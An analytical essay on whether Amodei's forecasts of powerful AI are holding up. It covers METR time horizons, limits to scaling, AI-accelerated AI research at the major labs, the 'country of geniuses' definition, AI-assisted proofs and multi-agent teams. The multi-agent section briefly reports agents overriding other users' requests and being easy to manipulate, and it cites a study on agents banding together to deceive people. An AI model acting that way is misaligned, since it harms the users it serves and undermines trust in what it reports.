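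The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1 would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore be one hour, a quarter of the four-hour headline figure.

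The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so if a model gets better only at very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter. This can lower the model's 80 percent horizon even though it has become no worse at anything, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the method's limits.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do two hours of an employee's work, because the people whom METR times are new to each task and so are slower than someone who knows the project.

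From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The more recent pace is closer to four months. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in November 2025, at slightly more than four hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 42 times as long as four hours, so models starting from four hours that November would need 5.4 doublings to reach it. They would get there in about January 2029 if each doubling took seven months, and in September 2027 if each took four.

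METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Over that year, a four-hour horizon would have grown to 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubled every four. A working week is 40 hours, so the horizon has grown slightly faster than even the faster projection. If the trend continues, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027.

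### How precise the measurements are

These figures have large error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

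Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model could already do most of the tasks in the test, so the estimate depended on a few very long ones. For many of those, METR had only guesses of how long a person would take. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The study of November 2026 added much longer tasks, which helps, but most of its human times are also estimates.

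Choices in the analysis matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test new models. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible error in the human times could make them all too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

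If every time horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. An error of 2.3 times in the November figure would shift the projected date for a horizon of one working month by only four or five months. ErnestScribbler named one possible exception. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong.

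Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI models. A 30-minute task is barely harder than a two-minute one, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years required little improvement in ability. Amodei's forecast depends more on the growth since then, which has been in the range where task length tracks difficulty well.

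This also explains how steady gains and exponential growth can describe the same progress. If a model's ability rises by a fixed amount each year, and each gain multiplies the length of the tasks it can do by the same factor, its time horizon grows exponentially while its index score rises in a straight line.

The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. AI companies train their models heavily on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, argues that METR "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on". A company could raise its model's position on the chart by buying more practice problems of the same kind, without intending to cheat. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude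 across all paid work.

### Whether the trend will continue

Moore's law held because chip makers planned for it and spent what it took. The growth of AI also depends on spending, and the inputs are finite. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, examined electricity, chips, data and the delays that arise when very many chips work together. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Starting from 10^26 in 2025 and growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest runs would reach 1.8 × 10^29 in 2030, just under that limit. The trend in compute could therefore continue until about the end of the decade, which is longer than Amodei's "small number of years" seems to require.

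Data may run short sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, because a model practicing on tasks produces its own data, but someone has to build the tasks and find a way to grade the model's attempts.

Money sets a later but firmer limit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest in ten years would cost over $6 trillion. Amodei similarly told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and that this obviously couldn't go on forever, since the economy is only so large.

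Exponential growth that meets a limit usually turns into an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The first half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to predict where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

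One reason to expect slower growth is that reinforcement learning started from a very low base. While it took up a small part of the training budget, a company could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up about half, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth of the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown for this reason. The November measurements still show the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

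A trend can also continue while its practical benefits slow, as happened with Moore's law. Around 2005, chip makers could no longer raise a processor's speed much without overheating it. The transistor count kept doubling as before, but ordinary programs stopped getting faster at the old rate. Similarly, the time horizon of AI models could keep growing without a matching increase in their usefulness at work.

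Amodei's general reply to such doubts is to point to AI's track record. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he complained that public opinion swings every few months between declaring that AI has hit a wall and celebrating a breakthrough, while its abilities have shown a "smooth, unyielding increase". He wrote that continued improvement was "not certain" but had a decade of evidence behind it. Skeptics have said several times that AI had hit a wall, and they were wrong.

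He also made the curve look steeper than it was. According to the essay, AI three years earlier had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Yet by January 2023 programmers had been using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, for over a year. OpenAI's Codex model had solved 29 percent of a set of short programming problems in 2021.

In February he told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential", by which he meant that AI would soon reach the country of geniuses, not that progress was about to run out. He was amazed that so few people had noticed how close it was. His evidence was that models had risen from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and then to PhD-level or professional work, and had already gone beyond that in programming. These steps are fairly even and describe fast progress, but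 they don't include a quantity that doubles.

### Tasks that are hard to mark

Apart from shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories there, Amodei's one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell at once whether the model succeeded, as it can with a proof or a program. Amodei was still almost sure that models would learn to do the other tasks, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't.

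Patel thought the distinction suggested that models don't generalize as people do. People are good at both kinds of work, so if models generalized the same way, there would be no reason to single out the tasks that a computer can check. Amodei answered that he could imagine a world in which models master everything checkable and much of the rest, but not quite all of it.

METR tested this directly in a November study. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's own research and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR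 used too few tasks of this kind to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

The gap also appears in daily work at the AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80 percent reliability, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the chart implied for the same models. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

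Some of that gap is probably an artifact. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or don't explain what they want, and such requests greatly shorten the horizon measured at high reliability. If 15 percent of the requests to the imaginary model with the four-hour horizon are impossible, it has to succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent overall. It can do that only for tasks of up to 15 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon falls from an hour to 15 minutes, although the model hasn't changed. Naam discusses this objection himself, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, is far ahead of the other two.

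A fourfold drop leaves most of a 33-fold or 41-fold gap unexplained, and impossible requests wouldn't slow the horizon's growth if their share stayed the same. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth lasts, the exponential in METR's chart will be a poor guide to when AI surpasses most people at their jobs.

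## AI that speeds up AI research

In his January essay, though not in the keynote, Amodei argued that extending the trend "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress", because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its own successors. By November 2026 there was good evidence that this was happening at Anthropic, and the speed-up had probably grown faster than he suggested in February. The evidence that AI could soon do this work without people is much weaker.

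### How the loop works

A company that wants a better model starts with an idea, such as a new way of rewarding good answers. Programmers write the code for it. The company trains small models with and without the change, compares them, and puts the change into its next large model if it helps. Most ideas fail, so progress depends heavily on how many a team can try. If an AI model writes the code in an hour instead of a day, the team can try more of them, and the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model also writes better code, so it saves more time on the one after it.

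In February Amodei told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier, which had been too little to matter. He compared the process to a snowball and sketched the speedup growing from 10 percent to 20, 25 and then 40 percent. If a new model takes 12 months without AI's help and these four speedups apply to four successive models, the models would take 10.9, 10, 9.6 and 8.6 months, or 39 months in total instead of 48. Saving nine months would be useful but not an explosion, and Amodei himself spoke of a "soft takeoff".

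The essay goes further and says the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next may be "only 1–2 years away", which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but many also use the term for AI that merely helps people build the next model. Companies can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun while their staff still run the research.

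Even a loop without people in it wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The loop accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the amount of research each new model requires. If every new model takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before but makes research only 1.2 times as fast, each generation takes 25 percent longer than the previous one. If each model instead makes research twice as fast, each generation takes 25 percent less time.

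### Amdahl's law

Amodei named the main obstacle himself when he mentioned Amdahl's law to Patel. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster AI makes those tasks, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. The unchanged work still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the sped-up work takes p/s.

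| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

A total gain of 18 percent, near the middle of Amodei's range, requires AI to speed up only about a sixth of the work tenfold. The 5 percent gain of six months earlier requires about a twentieth. Once AI makes a task ten times faster, speeding it up further adds little, as the last two columns show for the smaller shares. The large gains come from extending AI to the remaining work. Amodei drew the same conclusion and told Patel that removing whatever keeps the loop from closing was one of Anthropic's biggest priorities.

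The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. When writing code takes almost no time, a team can redesign its research around large numbers of quick experiments, which would raise the gain, or it can use the saved hours to write programs that hardly anyone needs.

### Why AI can write most of the code and save little time

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, a team spends 30 days choosing ideas and interpreting results, 20 days writing code, and 50 days waiting for training runs. If an AI model does all the programming ten times faster, the 20 days shrink to two and the project takes 82 days, so it goes 22 percent faster. If people need another six days to check and correct the code, the project takes 88 days and the gain falls to 14 percent. The training runs take as long as before because their speed depends on how many chips the team has.

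Patel made a similar point using the example of compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into the code that a chip runs. Compilers have written nearly all such code for decades, but nobody concludes that they do nearly all the work of software engineering. Amodei agreed. He said his forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code had come true at Anthropic, but he called this "a very weak criterion". He thinks it is a much bigger step for AI to do 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.

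Line counts also include code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool used for a single afternoon. That code raises AI's share of the total without saving anyone time.

### Trials with experienced programmers

Controlled trials can show how much time AI saves on programming. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

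Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up, including at AI companies. But the trial involved only 16 developers, who knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

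METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

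METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

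The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25 percent faster. If the missing tasks resembled those that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, including them would have raised the average only modestly. But the missing tasks were probably more extreme, since developers cared enough about them to keep them out of the experiment.

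When Patel brought up the 2025 trial, Amodei answered that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the results every few months in new models. This reply is weak, because although pressure gives a company a reason to want accurate figures, the developers in the trial weren't trying to fool themselves either. New models also reflect more chips and more staff. Patel asked why, if the gains were so large, the company with the best coding model didn't pull steadily ahead of the others. Amodei gave a better answer to this, saying that a 5 percent gain had been too small to separate the companies and that the advantage was only beginning to grow.

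### Tests of AI as a researcher

To build its successor unaided, AI has to choose what to try and interpret the results, as well as write the code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike the data it was built for.

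An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question but not its findings. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, rented chips for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and close to those the human researchers had started with.

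They then dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers criticized its drafts for many of the faults that human graders later found. It responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, whereas a good researcher would have reconsidered the method. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

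Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from trying many small changes to raise a known score. Agents are good at that, and according to Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work, they have beaten human experts at tasks such as making a small language model train faster. If most progress comes this way, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

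Agents haven't done as well at finding new methods, even when there is a score to improve. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models do training research without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked in the best runs resembled ones already published.

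Testing whether a model can invent a method is hard because each new model's training data includes the published research that a tester would like it to rediscover. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem by using unpublished papers, but experts must spend days grading each attempt.

### What AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. OpenAI also said that the amount of text the model produced per researcher had more than doubled, according to the news site The Decoder. This measures how much people use the model, and it has the same weakness as a count of lines of code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, states that none of them reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

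Google's statements are harder to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The section's second finding is that some parts of the research are being automated but people remain involved. According to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google describes agents as assistants that write most of its production code and fix bugs, while people must still review code changes before they are merged.

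That same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

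Part of the difference probably comes from loose use of the term. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design, train and debug models, and he did not claim that the loop runs on its own, as Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Four variants of one model family in five weeks are also compatible with a steady rise in capability, since they differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth. But a "major factor" in recent gains is still hard to reconcile with "no significant" acceleration, unless a lot changed in six weeks. The October finding comes from a formal risk assessment, so it probably deserves more weight than remarks in an interview.

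Anthropic's figures are the highest, and they rose through the year. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

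The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

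Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which could exaggerate the growth since. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

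METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80 percent figure is still a judgment, because nobody can observe how the same year at Anthropic would have gone without Claude.

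If the guess is right, AI alone raised the pace of improvement by roughly 80 percent, compared with Amodei's 15 to 20 percent in February. By Amdahl's law, AI's share of the work would have grown from about a sixth to about half, assuming AI does its share ten times faster. The conversion is rough because it treats a model's rising test scores as a direct measure of how fast people do research. Even a much lower figure would exceed both the 40 percent at the end of Amodei's snowball and the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

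Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It let METR disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions, including some the company might not have welcomed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

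METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from a trend in Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year, both within Amodei's window. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, but that full self-improvement had not arrived.

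A count of decisions, like a count of lines of code, gives small and large ones equal weight. The few decisions that people still make may well include which research direction to pursue and when to abandon it, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment handled worst. Todd's projection assumes that AI will take over this remaining work as quickly as it took over the programming.

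## The country of geniuses in a data center

Amodei has defined the AI he expects this research to produce much more precisely than he did in the keynote. By December 2026, no AI had met his full definition, but AI had met parts of it, most impressively in mathematics.

### From the essays to New Delhi

The image comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published in October 2024 to describe how the world might look if AI goes well. He finds the term AGI imprecise and loaded with science fiction, so he wrote about "powerful AI" instead and gave it six properties:

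1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, from video to a mouse and keyboard, and does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
3. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and it asks for clarification when necessary.
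4. It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

He summed all this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to discuss the dangers. He asked readers to imagine that "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser should assess them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported this in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, under a headline about every AI cluster having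 the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei had imagined one such country and had not predicted one per cluster.

Three and a half weeks later, in New Delhi, Amodei set a lower standard. In Digital Watch's transcript, he described agents "more capable than most humans at most things". He still said they would coordinate "at superhuman speed", but he left out any comparison to Nobel Prize winners, the millions of copies and the weeks of unsupervised work.

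Meeting the lower bar would be much less remarkable. India alone has tens of millions of university graduates, many of whom are probably more capable than most humans at most kinds of mental work. A country of such agents would be new because of its speed and price rather than its ability. It could still displace a lot of workers, but it gives little reason to expect the cures for ancient diseases that Amodei promised two sentences later, because that kind of research depends more on outstanding people than on large numbers of competent ones.

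Amodei had probably simplified the definition for his audience rather than changed his mind. That same month, Patel quoted a version that mentioned Nobel Prize winners, and Amodei recognized it as his own. Later in 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* again treated the country of geniuses and powerful AI as the same thing.

### Copies and speed

Training a large model occupies a huge number of chips for months. The company can then use the same chips to run many copies of the finished model at once. Each copy needs only a tiny share of the chips, because generating one token takes far less computation than training on trillions of tokens.

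A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model its training chips could run. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days uses about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. If the finished model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to write a token, which is plausible for a large model, the same chips could write about 58 million tokens a second. Amodei estimated in 2024 that models wrote a page in about 20 seconds, or roughly 33 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips could run about 1.7 million copies. But chips are less efficient at writing text than at training, because fetching the model's parameters from memory takes up much of the time. At a fifth of the efficiency, they could run about 350,000 copies. Training clusters keep growing, however, so Amodei's forecast of "millions" by about 2027 is reasonable.

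Copies also don't sleep. If a million of them work at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week, and a person works 40, they do the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 168 / 40 = 42 million full-time workers.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 times | 4.2 million |
| 1 million | 10 times | 42 million |
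| 1 million | 100 times | 420 million |
| 50 million | 10 times | 2.1 billion |

The number of copies, their speed and the absence of idle time are all assumptions. Speed is the most doubtful, because Amodei based his range on how fast models read and write a page, not on how fast they complete work. If a model writes 30 times as fast as a person but needs 30 pages of reasoning and failed attempts where the person needs one, it finishes no sooner. Amodei also notes in his definition that the model may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

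The 42 million workers are close to the 50 million people in the January essay, but that may be a coincidence. Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at 50 million, and he brought in speed separately. He wrote that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans, which is above the range in his definition. He then wrote that the country could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. If the 50 million are copies that each work ten times as fast as a person and never stop, they equal the 2.1 billion workers in the last row of the table. If the 50 million already includes the speed, the country is 42 times smaller. The difference hardly affects his security argument, since a country of either size would be alarming, but it would matter a great deal in an economic forecast.

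Such a workforce would be cheap by the standards of large companies. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens Claude Fable 5.2 writes. At that price, a million copies each writing 33 tokens a second all year would cost about $42 billion, or $1,000 for each of the 42 million equivalent workers. The tokens they read would cost extra, and agents often read far more than they write.

### The mathematical results of 2026

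One of Amodei's examples of Nobel-level intelligence is proving unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate.

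MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude worked. Alpöge steered the search, which began in a simpler setting and moved to one where combining two ideas looked possible. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two organizations that support Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day. The code also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis.

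Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Alpöge and Claude's work doesn't quite support that, because a mathematician guided the search. But few human collaborators have contributed to a result of this importance, so in mathematics Claude has a good claim to the level of ability that Amodei described.

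Two other results are better evidence of stamina and teamwork than of originality. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. To check such a proof by computer, mathematicians must formalize it, which means rewriting it in a language like Lean with every obvious step spelled out. They expected this to take years, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to do it since 2024. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished the formalization in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Their only mathematical guidance was an occasional instruction from the researcher Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from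 the result, only what formalization can now do.

The third result concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalized the proof in 24 days.

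Much of this was translation, but the project also found 34 significant places where the published record needed repair, and it produced a new result in group theory. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the most serious problem was in a published argument for one of the main theorems, so their proof takes another route. They had also given the agents an initial blueprint of the whole proof, which makes this weaker evidence of independent work than the Fermat run. Nine days later the company released another formalization, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

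### How well agents work in teams

Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a shared tree of mathematical statements, linked by proofs. Agents consult the tree to decide what to prove next, and they can build on a statement while another agent is still working on its proof. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can find and reuse what the team already has.

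*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat formalization with less specialized help, using general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's launch page for the model gives a time of 30 hours, almost certainly for the same run. That is about nine times as fast as the original 11 days, with at least ten times as many agents. Human teams that grow that much usually lose more efficiency to meetings and misunderstandings, although part of the agents' gain in speed must have come from the better model.

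Formal proofs suit teams of agents unusually well because the work splits into thousands of exact statements and the proof checker Lean rejects faulty proofs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which covers less orderly work, finds that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear answers, but struggle when they must work as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no boss.

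In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and shared their findings on a forum. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that they found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. The team used about a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of its finds were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination still helped, because the team decided for itself where to look and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

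Other experiments had worse results. When the researchers divided the important facts among several agents, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent could with all the facts. Making agents more skeptical led them to suppress correct objections, while making them more open made them easier to manipulate.

In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget.

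Amodei's phrase about coordinating at superhuman speed therefore fits the team that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, but not yet agents that have to negotiate or combine what they know. The copies in his definition collaborate "in the same way humans would", which is a demanding standard for negotiating and combining knowledge.

### What is still missing

The hardware to run about a million copies probably exists already, and models write at the speed Amodei specified. Fable 5.2 also has a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

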